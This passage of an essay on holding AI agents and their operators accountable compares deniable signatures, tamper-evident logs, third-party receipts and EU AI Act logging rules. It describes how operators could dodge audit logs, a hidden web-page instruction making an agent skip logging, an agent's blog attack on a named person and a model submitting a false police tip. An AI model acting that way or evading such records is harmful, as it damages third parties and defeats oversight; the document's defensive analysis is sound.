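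*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) applies deniability to AI outputs more directly. It suggests that an AI developer's usage policy could restrict who can verify a model's outputs in a given context. For instance, a clinic could confirm what its medical assistant had told a patient, while someone who stole the transcript could not. The paper also notes a limitation of deniable messages, which assume no trust between the recipient and the third party. If Charlie trusts Bob, he will believe Bob without a signature. Similarly, a court that finds the client honest may accept his testimony that the tenth email came from the firm, despite the missing signature.

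Owners have a real interest in deniability, but selective attestation doesn't reliably serve it, because the operator decides what to sign. If an owner uses a company's agent to look for a new job, the company can sign every application, creating permanent proof of a search the owner wanted to keep quiet. It can also leave the agent's mistakes unsigned so that it can disown them.

### A rule for every message or a choice after reading it

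Off-the-Record messaging makes every message equally deniable, whatever it says, and users accept this rule before they write anything. An operator practising selective attestation can instead read an output first, or wait for a complaint, and then decide whether to provide proof of its origin.

The privacy argument doesn't apply well to that choice. Borisov and colleagues wanted Bob to be certain that he was talking to Alice. The client who receives the unsigned tenth email can't be certain who sent it, because withholding the signature removes that assurance for the client as well as for everyone else. A firm that only wanted to keep its correspondence from outsiders could use a MAC or a designated-verifier proof, and its client would still know that the email was genuine.

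Selective signing is also poor protection for people with something legitimate to hide. If a dissident signs her harmless messages and leaves the dangerous ones unsigned, the police can find the dangerous ones by looking for missing signatures. A rule that made every message deniable would prevent this.

*The Snowden Phone* (Johansen, Mujaj et al., 2018), a survey of secure messaging apps, lists "message unlinkability" as a kind of deniability. It means that convincing a judge someone wrote one message in a conversation gives no evidence that they wrote the others. The operator benefits from something similar, since valid signatures on nine emails don't show who sent a tenth, unsigned one. But the operator can also cite the nine signed emails when claiming the tenth is fake. Alice can't do that with Off-the-Record messages, because none of them is signed.

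The accountant's position also differs from Bob's. Alice and Bob both know they are off the record, and Bob can refuse to act on anything he might later need to prove. The accountant took no part in the conversation that damaged her. Much the same is true of Scott Shambaugh. A blog post like the one attacking him has no particular recipient to convince, so deniable authentication offers nothing there. Anyone defending that post's deniability would have to rely on the case for anonymous speech, and a whistleblower can remain anonymous while using a ring signature to show at least that they belong to some relevant group.

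A defender of selective attestation could point out that people have always chosen which statements to put on record. A manager who expects trouble phones instead of writing, and nobody proposes to ban that. But the manager has to choose before speaking and can't do so for every sentence. An operator could have a second model read each of an agent's outputs and sign only those it rated harmless, thousands of times a day and at almost no cost.

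The case for deniability still supports letting an operator choose which kinds of message to sign, provided it announces the choice in advance. An operator might say that its agent signs everything it sends to clients and suppliers, and that its chats with the firm's own staff are deniable. Borisov and colleagues draw a similar line between contracts and casual talk. A useful test is whether someone who knew the rule, but hadn't read the message, could predict whether it would be signed. The unsigned tenth email fails this test because it went to a client and the operator signed the other client emails. An operator could still write a self-serving rule, such as one that exempts any message about a named person, but clients could see the exemption and object to it.

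### Proof for a moderator only

Message franking offers a middle course. A message stays deniable to the public, but the recipient can prove it to a designated moderator. Facebook introduced it in 2016 for encrypted chats in Messenger, where the company could not read messages and so could not tell whether a user reporting abuse had made the message up. It works as follows:

1. The sender's app picks a random one-time key and uses it to compute a tag for the message. It encrypts the message and the one-time key together, and attaches the tag outside the encryption.
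2. The platform sees the tag but not the message. It computes a second tag, covering the first one and the details of who sent it to whom and when, with a secret key that only the platform holds.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks the first tag. If it doesn't fit, the app discards the message, so a sender can't get an unreportable message through.
4. To report abuse, the recipient sends the platform the message, the one-time key and both tags. The platform recomputes the tags and learns whether that account really sent those words.

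Outsiders can check the first tag, but anyone could have made one for any text. They can't check the second without the platform's secret key. Neither tag therefore proves to a newspaper or a blackmailer that a stolen chat history is authentic.

Suppose the firm's agent had to send all ten emails through a service that worked this way. The client could report the tenth, and the moderator could confirm to a court that the firm's account had sent it. The other nine would remain deniable, and the moderator would not read them unless somebody reported them. However, the accountant would need the client to forward the one-time key and the tags along with the text of the email. With only the text, she would have nothing for the moderator to check.

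Email would need a different design because it has no single platform between sender and recipient. Jakobsson and colleagues' proofs can be addressed to several verifiers at once, so that forging one would require all of them to work together. The agent could address a proof to both the client and a moderator. Each would be convinced because they would know they had not helped to forge it, but outsiders could not rule out that the two had colluded. Damgård, Haagh and colleagues develop signatures of this type for group chats in *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures*. The client's mail software would have to reject any message whose proof left out the moderator. Otherwise, the operator could leave the moderator out of the proof for the tenth email.

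Both designs apply the same rule to every message, so the operator cannot make exceptions. They establish only which account sent the email, so the operator can still make other excuses. A mail gateway that kept encrypted receipts might strike a similar balance.

The arrangement also depends on who the moderator is. If a firm ran its own franking service, the accountant would have to bring her complaint to the firm she was complaining about. If a government appointed the moderator, a dissident could not deny her messages to the government, which she had most reason to fear, though she could deny them to everyone else.

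## The case for requiring operators to log every action

In Facebook's message franking, the recipient's app discards any message without a valid tag, so the sender cannot get a message through without leaving evidence. Supporters of compulsory logging want a similar rule for an agent's important actions. The operator would have to record every action of a designated kind, such as every outgoing email, whether or not it turned out well. A law could require this, or the agent's software could block each such action until it was recorded.

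If operators had to log every action, nobody would have to guess what a missing signature means. A firm required to log every email would either have an entry for the one about the accountant or have to explain why it was missing. But the firm might claim that the email was forged, and a log that everyone believes is complete would support that claim. If operators can still leave things out, compulsory logging could make the accountant worse off than voluntary signing does, because people give more weight to an official record than to an obviously partial one.

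### Chaining three emails

In a hash chain, each entry's digest depends on everything before it. Take the last three of the firm's ten emails: a delivery date, a price quote and the false claim about the accountant. D₇ is the digest stored with the seventh email, and H is the hash function that computes it. The logger computes:

D₈ = H(email 8, D₇)

D₉ = H(email 9, D₈)

D₁₀ = H(email 10, D₉)

A checker recomputes the digests in order and compares them with the stored ones. The firm could tamper with its log before anyone checks it.

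| What the firm does | What a checker who has only the log finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the price in the ninth email | D₉ no longer matches |
| Deletes the ninth email | D₁₀ no longer matches |
| Swaps the eighth and ninth emails | The digests stop matching at the eighth entry |
| Changes the ninth email and recomputes D₉ and D₁₀ | Everything matches |
| Deletes the tenth email | Everything matches, and the log ends at nine |
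| Never logs the tenth email | Everything matches, and the log ends at nine |

The firm's own signature on D₁₀ wouldn't help much, because the firm could change the log and sign a new digest. An outsider with a copy of the original D₁₀ would notice if the firm recomputed the digests or deleted the tenth email. But if the firm never logged that email, the outsider would have no D₁₀ to check against.

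### Making old entries harder to rewrite

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, wanted to stop an intruder who takes over a machine from rewriting what it has already logged. Their method, which they had set out a year earlier in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, adds a secret key that changes with every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere both know the first key. The logger uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute a message authentication code on the latest digest. It then computes the next key and erases the old one:

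Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

Nobody can run H in reverse, so an intruder who breaks in after the ninth email can't work out the keys for the first nine, a property called forward security. The intruder can delete those entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first one, so it will detect the tampering when it next receives the log.

Forward security doesn't protect anything logged after an attacker takes over the machine. From then on, as Schneier and Kelsey put it, the machine will record "whatever the attacker wants it to write". It also relies on the machine erasing its old keys, so an operator who has controlled the machine from the start can save the first key and rewrite any entry that the trusted machine hasn't yet received. Forward security therefore protects an honest firm from hackers better than it protects the accountant from the firm.

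Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines exchange digests and enter them in each other's logs. Anyone rewriting one log would then have to alter the others too. But checking a long chain against an outside digest is slow, because the checker has to recompute every link in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the digests in a tree instead. The logger hashes neighbouring digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root remains. To prove that an email is in the log, it supplies the email and the few digests needed to recompute the root. For a log of 80 million events, such a proof is about 3 KB, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB. The logger can also prove that today's root extends yesterday's without changing any earlier entry.

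Efficient proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that whoever runs the logger can safely tamper with a new event if they know that nobody will audit it. The logger could also show one root to the client and another to the accountant, so people who hold roots need to compare them. The design also relies on whoever submits an event to submit it correctly. In the firm's case, the agent's software submits the events, and the operator controls that software.

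*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logger that groups an agent's events into batches and publishes a digest of each batch on a public blockchain, so everyone sees the same digest. In tests on simulated workloads, the logger caught every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to present two versions of the same history, with no false alarms.

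The operator can still rewrite log entries until a checkpoint covers them. One test configuration used batches of 100 events. An agent that logged only its ten emails a day would take ten days to fill a batch, so the firm would have more than a week to see who complained. Publishing 100,000 events in batches of that size cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent per checkpoint, so the firm could afford a checkpoint for every email. Even then, the recorder would protect only the events it received, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly rule out completeness as a goal.

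### Numbering each channel

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) is a design for investigating harm caused by groups of agents. It starts from the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects". It places recorders at five points: where an agent calls a model, calls a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers the entries in each channel. If the email channel goes from 8 to 10, an entry is missing, and an alarm can go off as soon as number 10 arrives.

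When one part of the system records emails and another stores them, sequence numbers can reveal deletions that the hash chain misses. If the storage part drops the ninth email and builds a valid chain from the rest, the numbers still skip from 8 to 10. But if the last email is dropped, no gap appears until another email follows. The recorder must also assign each number before anyone decides whether to keep the entry. If the operator's software numbers only the emails it keeps, nine kept emails get the numbers 1 to 9, and the omission leaves no gap.

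To make that harder, the recorders in HANSARD keep their signing keys in a protected part of the processor, but Sardianos and colleagues concede that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder from within one organisation's systems. Records held by other organisations can do no more than expose the inconsistency. They therefore allow a finding to name the responsible party only if independent recorders in separate organisations support it. Under that rule, the firm's own log could never prove by itself that the firm was responsible.

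If no recorder covers a channel, its missing records leave no gap in the log. HANSARD therefore has the operator publish a signed list, before the system starts, of the channels it records and those it knows it does not record. A court could then distinguish evidence the operator never arranged to collect from evidence that had disappeared. An operator could leave email off the list, but would have to do so openly and in advance. HANSARD is so far only a design.

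### No entry, no email

An alarm for gaps in the log goes off after the email has been sent. Keita and Homan would instead block the email until the log has an entry for it.

Their definition of agent non-repudiation covers the existence, content and order of every designated action, and a checker must be able to identify which entry was altered as well as reject the log. The content guarantee applies to what the log recorded at the time, because rerunning the agent may give a different output and so wouldn't settle a dispute. When agents create helper agents, each entry also names the helper and the agent that owns it, so the firm couldn't later blame the tenth email on a different helper.

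For a log of emails to be complete by construction, one component has to write each entry and only then release the message.

Telling an agent to "log every email you send" fails this test, because the email tool works whether or not the agent obeys. A web page might contain a hidden instruction to skip the entry, or the operator might delete the instruction to log. To meet the requirement, the firm would have to prevent the agent from sending email by itself, in practice by giving the mail account's password only to the recording component. If the agent could find the password in a file, it could still send email without logging it.

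The software writes the entry before it sends the email, so the log needs a second entry to show whether the mail server accepted the message. If the software crashes between writing the first entry and sending the email, the log will list an email that was never sent. This is better than omitting an email that was sent, because the accountant can check a false entry against the client's inbox.

The agent also has to stop when the recorder fails. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adopts this principle for security controls generally, allowing an action only if every control that applies to it confirms. If the firm let its agent keep working during an outage, anyone could send an unlogged email by switching off the recorder.

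### K-Veritas in use

K-Veritas, Keita and Homan's tool, can record an agent in roughly this way. The outside service first signs the designation. A hook where the agent calls its tools then adds a chained entry before each designated action, and the service signs the last digest when the session closes.

Everything between those two signatures can happen on the operator's computer. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a software-only tool can't withstand someone who controls the operating system, and the operator usually does. Such an operator could remove the entry for the tenth email, recompute the later digests and submit a new final digest, and the service couldn't detect the change. The tool therefore doesn't yet meet their own definition, which requires it to withstand the operator. They plan to add hardware-backed protection.

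K-Veritas is mainly for scientific experiments, where a researcher might hide failed runs as an operator might hide embarrassing emails. The researcher types "kveritas run" before the usual command. The tool records what the program prints, fingerprints the source code before and after the run, and measures processor and memory use every second. Because the outside service registers every run, a researcher who tried twenty settings and kept the best result would get a report listing twenty runs, with one kept.

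The researcher could still do the twenty runs without K-Veritas and repeat only the best one with it. Keita and Homan say that registering the experimental plan in advance would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. An agent's operator could similarly use a recorded session for routine work and an unrecorded one for anything risky.

The tool's public registry held 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote. One is for a 1.8-second evaluation and, according to its report, there were too few measurements to judge whether the hardware activity fitted a single computation. An agent log could likewise list the periods and channels it didn't cover.

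### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). This requirement covers how companies build the systems.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep its logs. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system, which include most operators. Both must keep the logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under Article 21, authorities can ask a provider for access to its logs.

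These duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

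The amendment did not change the wording of the three logging articles. However, the adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) lets the European Commission limit certain duties for AI in regulated products where product-safety law already protects people equally well. These include the duties in Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out the details.

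Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the records they have. If a high-risk system logged the tenth email and the company deleted the entry a month later, the company would breach Article 26. But none of the three articles requires hash chains, signatures or outside checkpoints, so a log can meet their wording even if nobody could detect the deletion.

Article 12 determines whether the entry had to exist. It covers events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, which is narrower than every action. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A checker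 could compare a log with that list. Other providers must decide for themselves which events are relevant, so they have some freedom to leave out awkward ones.

A legal duty of completeness would have to specify which actions must be logged and forbid the agent from taking them without a log entry. Technical standards could supply some of this detail, because under the Act a system that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Current agent protocols provide little support for such logging. Sardianos and colleagues report that MCP, which connects agents to tools, has no audit feature, and that A2A, which connects agents to each other, has only an identifier for matching related messages. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that defines a hash-chained log format for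 agents but includes no blockchain checkpoints and no way to disclose single entries.

Even a log of every input, output and tool call may be too narrow. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor human oversight, which such logs don't capture. In the MJ Rathbun case, the missing evidence was what the operator had told the agent.

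The Act would probably not help the accountant. An agent that handles a small firm's correspondence doesn't obviously fall into any high-risk category, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which may describe Rathbun's operator. The logging articles also give her no right to see a log. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough either, since lawsuits often take longer. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the digests for years, even after the operator has deleted the contents.

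### Cost

The cryptography needed to record every action takes little time or storage, which helps answer the objection an operator could raise that logging would be slow and expensive. The Agent Flight Recorder typically adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so recording ten emails a day would add less than 2 MB a year. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that controls and records what agents do on a person's own computer. It handles about 400 actions a second, typically taking less than 1.3 milliseconds for each.

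Most of the expense of logging every action comes from storing the contents of the entries, routing every tool through the recorder, and work stopping whenever the recorder stops. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether operators could afford to record all five of their points at full scale.

A narrower designation would cost less if it covered only emails, payments, public posts and other actions that affect outsiders, and not the thousands of file reads and drafts behind them. But it would leave out the operator's instructions, so the accountant could prove that the agent sent the tenth email without learning whether anyone had told it to. I would include the instructions, since they are short compared with everything else an agent reads, and they would let the accountant check the excuse that is otherwise hardest to test, that no one told the agent to act.

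### Privacy

A complete log of an agent's work may contain details of its owner's medical problems, job applications and private messages. Supporters of compulsory logging can answer that the operator doesn't have to let everyone read it. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each entry has its own encryption key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't use them to read anything else. However, tool names and times of use stay readable, and a court that obtained the master key for a batch could open every entry in it.

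Operators can also delete old entries. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a logger remove them under agreed rules and prove that it removed nothing else. Data protection law can override the AI Act's retention period, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Suppose the firm deletes the tenth email but keeps its digest. The accountant could hash her own copy and show that it matches, provided she has the exact text the recorder hashed. A thief could authenticate a stolen email the same way. Encryption keeps strangers from reading the log, but it doesn't restore the deniability that Borisov and colleagues wanted for casual conversation. The law could protect some of that deniability by exempting kinds of message named in advance, such as chats with the firm's own staff.

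### A logger on the operator's own machine

The hardest objection to answer is that the operator runs the logger. With PunkGo, an agent can't skip its entries, because its actions have to pass through the program. But anyone with administrator rights on the computer can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. Zhang accepts this limitation for now. PunkGo is meant to give people a complete record of what agents do on their behalf, and they have little reason to falsify a record that they keep for their own benefit. The accountant, however, needs a record that the person with administrator rights can't falsify.

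One reply is to run the recorder in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that even the computer's administrator can't easily read or change. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program running inside. This setup would make it much harder for the firm to rewrite the log or replace the recorder with a copy that keeps a false log, but it wouldn't stop the firm from running a second agent on another computer with a different mail account.

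The law could also penalise the firm for running any agent without a recorder. To enforce this, somebody would first have to connect the unrecorded email to the firm, which is what the accountant was already trying to do.

Compulsory logging would still make omissions harder. Keita and Homan say that faking a result currently takes only a text editor, but with their tool it would take real computation or a compromised operating system. Similarly, a firm with a tamper-resistant recorder and frequent checkpoints couldn't wait until the accountant complained to disown the email. It would have to decide to avoid the recorder before the agent sent anything.

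Logging every action matters most when an agent does something its operator didn't expect. If Rathbun's operator was telling the truth about not ordering the attack, they would have had no reason to avoid logging that night, and the log would have shown what they told the agent. An operator who planned an attack could also plan to keep it out of the log.

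## The case for records written by someone other than the operator

An operator who runs the logger can leave things out of the log. Some designers therefore think the party under suspicion shouldn't produce the evidence, and want the record to come from whoever the agent had to deal with, such as the mail service that carried its email, the website that accepted its form or the company whose model it called. Such a party, which keeps its own record outside the operator's control, is a second writer. The operator in the example could still refuse to sign the tenth email, but the mail service would have a record of all ten.

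In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) traces the idea of third-party records to Mesopotamian contracts of about 3000 BCE, on which named witnesses pressed their own seals into the clay. Notaries and court reporters do similar work now. Commercial tools for monitoring agents, by contrast, mostly collect their data from inside the agent's own software.

Whether a gateway counts as a second writer depends on who runs it. The mail gateway that exposed the missing email in Zhao's constructed case belonged to the firm, which could have edited the gateway's list as well as the agent's log. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a format for receipts that a gateway signs each time it allows or blocks an action an agent attempts. A receipt can cite outside evidence, such as a fund administrator's confirmation that the firm has a right to some data.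 Farley warns that the signer fills in every field, including the administrator's name. Readers should treat the evidence as independent only if it carries the administrator's own signature, they got the administrator's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, and they have grounds to think the signer doesn't control that key. Otherwise an operator could create two keys and sign the receipt with one and the supposed confirmation with the other.

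### How Sello works

Figuera's protocol, Sello, borrows from Apple's network for finding lost items. An AirTag can't report its own location, so passing iPhones report it in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read. In Sello, the services an agent calls report on the agent, as the iPhones do for the tag.

The agent carries an authorization token, a signed file that shows services what it may do. The token also contains the owner's public encryption key. Its issuer signs the whole file, so an operator who swapped in a different key, to stop the owner reading the receipts, would break the signature. When the agent calls a service, for instance to send an email, the following happens:

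1. The service checks the issuer's signature on the token.
2. It does what the agent asked, or refuses.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and digests of what the agent sent and what the service returned.
4. It encrypts this receipt with the owner's public key.
5. It adds a short readable header and signs the whole thing with its own private key.
6. It posts the result to a transparency log, a public, append-only log whose contents outsiders can check for changes.
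7. The log returns a proof that it has added the entry.

The header includes a reference number, r = SHA-256(token), where SHA-256 is a standard digest function. To reconstruct what the agent did, the owner computes r from a copy of the token and retrieves every log entry under that number. The owner checks the log's proof and the service's signature on each entry before decrypting it.

The operator never holds a service's signing key, so it can't forge or alter a receipt. Someone who steals the key can forge receipts and give them false dates. Sello therefore uses the time the log added each entry, which the thief can't backdate. Owners reject receipts signed with the stolen key if the log added them after the service revoked it. They still accept forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation.

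Figuera compared Sello with seven other receipt projects and rated none of the seven as having receipts signed by the receiving service. In most, the agent's own platform or a gateway on the operator's side signs. That rating seems harsh for Signet, because Figuera also reports that tool servers using Signet have signed their responses with their own keys since version 0.4.

### Low costs and missing receipts

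On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time, and checking one took 0.28. A receipt is 467 bytes however long the email is, because it contains digests instead of text. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

These figures leave out the time it takes to reach a public log, since Figuera tested against a stand-in on the same machine. A service can keep the agent fast by posting its receipts to the log afterwards, but this gives up the guarantee Keita and Homan wanted, that no action takes effect before its entry exists. If the mail service crashed just after sending the tenth email, it might never issue a receipt for it.

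Sello covers only what passes through a participating service. If the agent sends the tenth email through a server that doesn't issue receipts, the owner finds nine receipts and no sign of a tenth. Figuera suggests that certain services could post a signal every few seconds during a session, so that a gap would look suspicious, but concedes that the operator could block the signals. A steady signal from one mail service also wouldn't show that the agent hadn't used another.

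An operator with a second token can disown an email even more easily. The owner searches under the token it knows about, so if the operator sends the tenth email through the same service with the second token, the receipt appears in the log under a number the owner has never seen.

A service can also collude with the operator and sign receipts for things that never happened. Figuera proposes checking each receipt against other services, because a genuine action often involves several. A receipt that none of the others supports deserves suspicion. That might work for a purchase that passes through a shop and a bank, but an email may involve only one service.

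The log can prove that it contains an entry, but an owner who asks for every entry under r has to trust the log to return them all. If it returned only nine of the ten receipts, no check would reveal the omission. The omission might be unintentional, because Rekor, the public log that Sello uses, may have no index for these reference numbers. An owner could download the whole log and search it, or search several logs if the services had posted each receipt to all of them. A log could also sign a statement that its results are complete, but the current version of Sello doesn't specify how.

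No service issued Sello receipts when Figuera wrote in May 2026. Figuera's answer to why any would is "they wouldn't", because no law, customer or commercial pressure gave them a reason to.

### What the accountant could obtain

Sello is designed to protect an owner from an operator. Suppose the small firm rents its agent from another company, which signs nine emails and disowns the tenth. The firm can decrypt the mail service's receipt to show that the agent sent the tenth email, which would help if the firm wanted the other company to pay for the damage.

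If the firm runs the agent itself, it is both owner and operator, so the only party able to read the receipts is the one the accountant is complaining about. The firm can refuse to decrypt them or say it has lost the key, and without the key nobody can ever read them.

| Evidence about the tenth email | Who can read it | What the accountant would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt's header and its time in the log | Anyone | A certain mail service dealt with some agent at that time |
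| The token | The firm and the services it used | How many receipts the log returns for that agent |
| The encrypted part of the receipt | The firm | Whether the digest fits her copy of the email |
| The mail service's ordinary records | The mail service | Which account sent the email, and perhaps the text |

Her best chance is probably to ask a court for the mail service's ordinary records, which may exist whether or not anyone uses Sello.

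Figuera suggests that a service could encrypt each receipt for a regulator as well as the owner, so that the regulator could read it without the owner's help. Figuera hasn't built this, and the scheme would need a regulator interested in small firms' email.

I think a simpler change would serve her better. The mail service could attach a readable receipt to the email. The client already has the text, so the receipt would reveal little, and the client could pass it on to her. It would resemble the DKIM signatures many mail servers already add, but would also show that the sender had used an agent's token, which would help distinguish the agent's email from an employee's. The drawback, which Specter and colleagues also see in DKIM, is that anyone who stole the client's mailbox would get the proof along with the emails.

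Sello would have helped Scott Shambaugh even less than it would have helped the accountant. Any receipts from GitHub would have gone to the attacking agent's anonymous operator, because the agent was theirs, and they already knew that.

Receipts from mail services and websites also can't show what an operator told an agent. The model provider could fill part of this gap, because it is a service the agent calls and its receipts would contain a digest of each prompt. This wouldn't work for operators who run an open model on their own hardware.

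### How browsers came to refuse unlogged certificates

Operators would find receipts harder to avoid if the people and services that deal with agents refused anything without one. This demands much more of services than keeping records does. If the client's mail service had refused emails without receipts, the tenth email could not have reached the client without one.

The best precedent is Certificate Transparency. When a browser opens a secure connection to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain. Any authority that browsers trust can generally issue a certificate for any domain. In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued certificates for Google's domains. Someone then used those certificates to spy on people in Iran. Google hadn't asked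 for them, and there was no public list where it could have found them.

Google engineers proposed that certificate authorities enter every certificate in public logs, and they published a specification in 2013. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a version of it to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, usually a day. The authority normally puts the timestamp in the certificate, and the browser checks that it comes from a log the browser recognises. The browser doesn't usually check that the certificate is in the log, so the system relies on outsiders to catch logs that fail to add certificates on time.

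Chrome brought in the requirement gradually. In 2015 it stopped showing its green address bar for premium certificates that weren't logged. Later that year, the logs showed that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had created a test certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Chrome responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. It then extended the rule to all public authorities for certificates issued after April 2018, and showed a full-page warning to visitors if a site broke the rule. Apple adopted a similar rule later in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2025.

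Before browsers required certificates to be logged, logging did little for a website's owner. It didn't stop a thief from using an unlogged certificate, and some companies disliked public logs because they exposed the names of internal servers. Once Chrome refused unlogged certificates, a site that used one would lose visitors, so certificate authorities made logging part of their service, and most site owners never had to think about it. The rule also made a thief's unlogged certificate far less useful, which gave owners more reason to watch the logs for certificates they hadn't ordered.

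Under a similar rule for email, mail services would reject any message without a logged receipt. A firm could then cite a missing receipt as real evidence that an email was fake, but it couldn't make that argument about an email that a mail service had accepted.

But browser makers were in an unusually strong position, because there were only a few of them, Chrome had more than half the market, and a certificate is of little use unless browsers accept it. No such checkpoint covers everyone who might read an agent's output. MJ Rathbun's attack appeared on a blog, and a reader's browser doesn't check who wrote a page.

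A certificate is also easy to recognise, but a mail service can't reliably tell an agent's unsigned email from a person's. It would have to either demand receipts from everybody or let operators pass their agents off as employees. Mail providers already apply some rules to people and software alike, such as Gmail's requirement since February 2024 that bulk senders sign their messages with DKIM. The tenth email could have met that rule without revealing that an agent sent it.

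### Signed requests and signed payments

Websites are better placed than mail services to refuse agents, because an agent needs something from them. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator signs requests with its own key, but the website keeps the signed requests, so the operator can't later withdraw the evidence. If the website also refuses unsigned requests, the operator can't sign only the harmless ones.

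Signatures would replace some weak ways of identifying bots, which Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare described at a July 2025 session of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2025). Sites can identify a bot by the name it provides, but anyone can copy that name. They can use its IP address, but only if the operator publishes its addresses. They can also look up the domain name behind an address, but this causes operational problems.

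A Web Bot Auth signature must identify the site that the agent is contacting, but it need not cover what the agent types into a form. A website could therefore prove that an operator's agent had visited, but not what the agent wrote.

Few agents sign so far. A shop that refused every unsigned agent would turn away nearly all the agents that Arkose Labs counted as legitimate, along with the customers behind them. Chrome avoided a similar problem by applying its rule only to new certificates, so existing sites kept working until they renewed. Websites could likewise start by requiring signatures only for risky actions, such as opening an account or posting in public. Even then, an agent that uses an ordinary browser can look like a person, so the rule would mostly affect operators who admit to running agents.

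Payments are easier to control, because a bank or card network already stands between buyer and seller and can decline the transaction. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the buyer signs a mandate that authorises the agent's purchase. The mandate covers the exact items and price if the buyer is present, or sets limits, such as a type of product and a maximum price, if the agent shops alone. A seller or payment company with a copy of the mandate can show what the buyer agreed to. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched a month later, builds on Web Bot Auth.

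In May 2026 Figuera described payment protocols for agents, including Stripe's and Skyfire's, as still emerging. Figuera thinks these protocols could solve Sello's adoption problem if payment depended on receipts, because a service that didn't issue receipts wouldn't get paid.

Evidence that satisfies a seller may leave out details that someone harmed by the purchase would need. Farley's draft includes a spending receipt that shows a purchase is within an organisation's limits but deliberately omits the organisation's name, the agent's identity and the chain of people who authorised the purchase.

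### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model indicated on the site's form that it might have information about one of the cases. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

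Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip. The police then found the message in the site's records. It had been there the whole time, but they hadn't known that it existed, that an AI model had written it, or whose model it was.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on several such incidents. It leaves the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic says it notified each government agency involved. The police therefore learned the source of the tip from the operator, which had investigated its own model and chosen to tell them.

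Sello might have helped Anthropic find the mistake sooner, since the website would have encrypted its receipt for Anthropic as the agent's owner. The police couldn't have read that receipt. The agent's token would have been more useful to the police, because the site would have seen from it on 18 July that it was dealing with an agent and who had issued the agent's credentials.

Refusing unsigned tips would be harder to justify. A tip line needs reports from people who are afraid to give their names, and requiring everyone to prove their identity would deter them. If the signing requirement applied only to agents, the model could still have filled in the form as a person would.

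### The AUDIT proposal

The police website had the tip, and Anthropic could trace it to its own test, but nothing connected the two until Anthropic made contact. AUDIT, a proposal at the IETF, is meant to make records from different organisations easier to connect.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent deals with a booking agency's agent, which deals with an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

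In this design, the user, the agent and each service keep separate records. Services record each request as they received it, regardless of what the agent reports. Every request carries a shared identifier, which each party copies into its own records. An auditor can then compare what the user asked for, what authority each agent passed on and what each service did.

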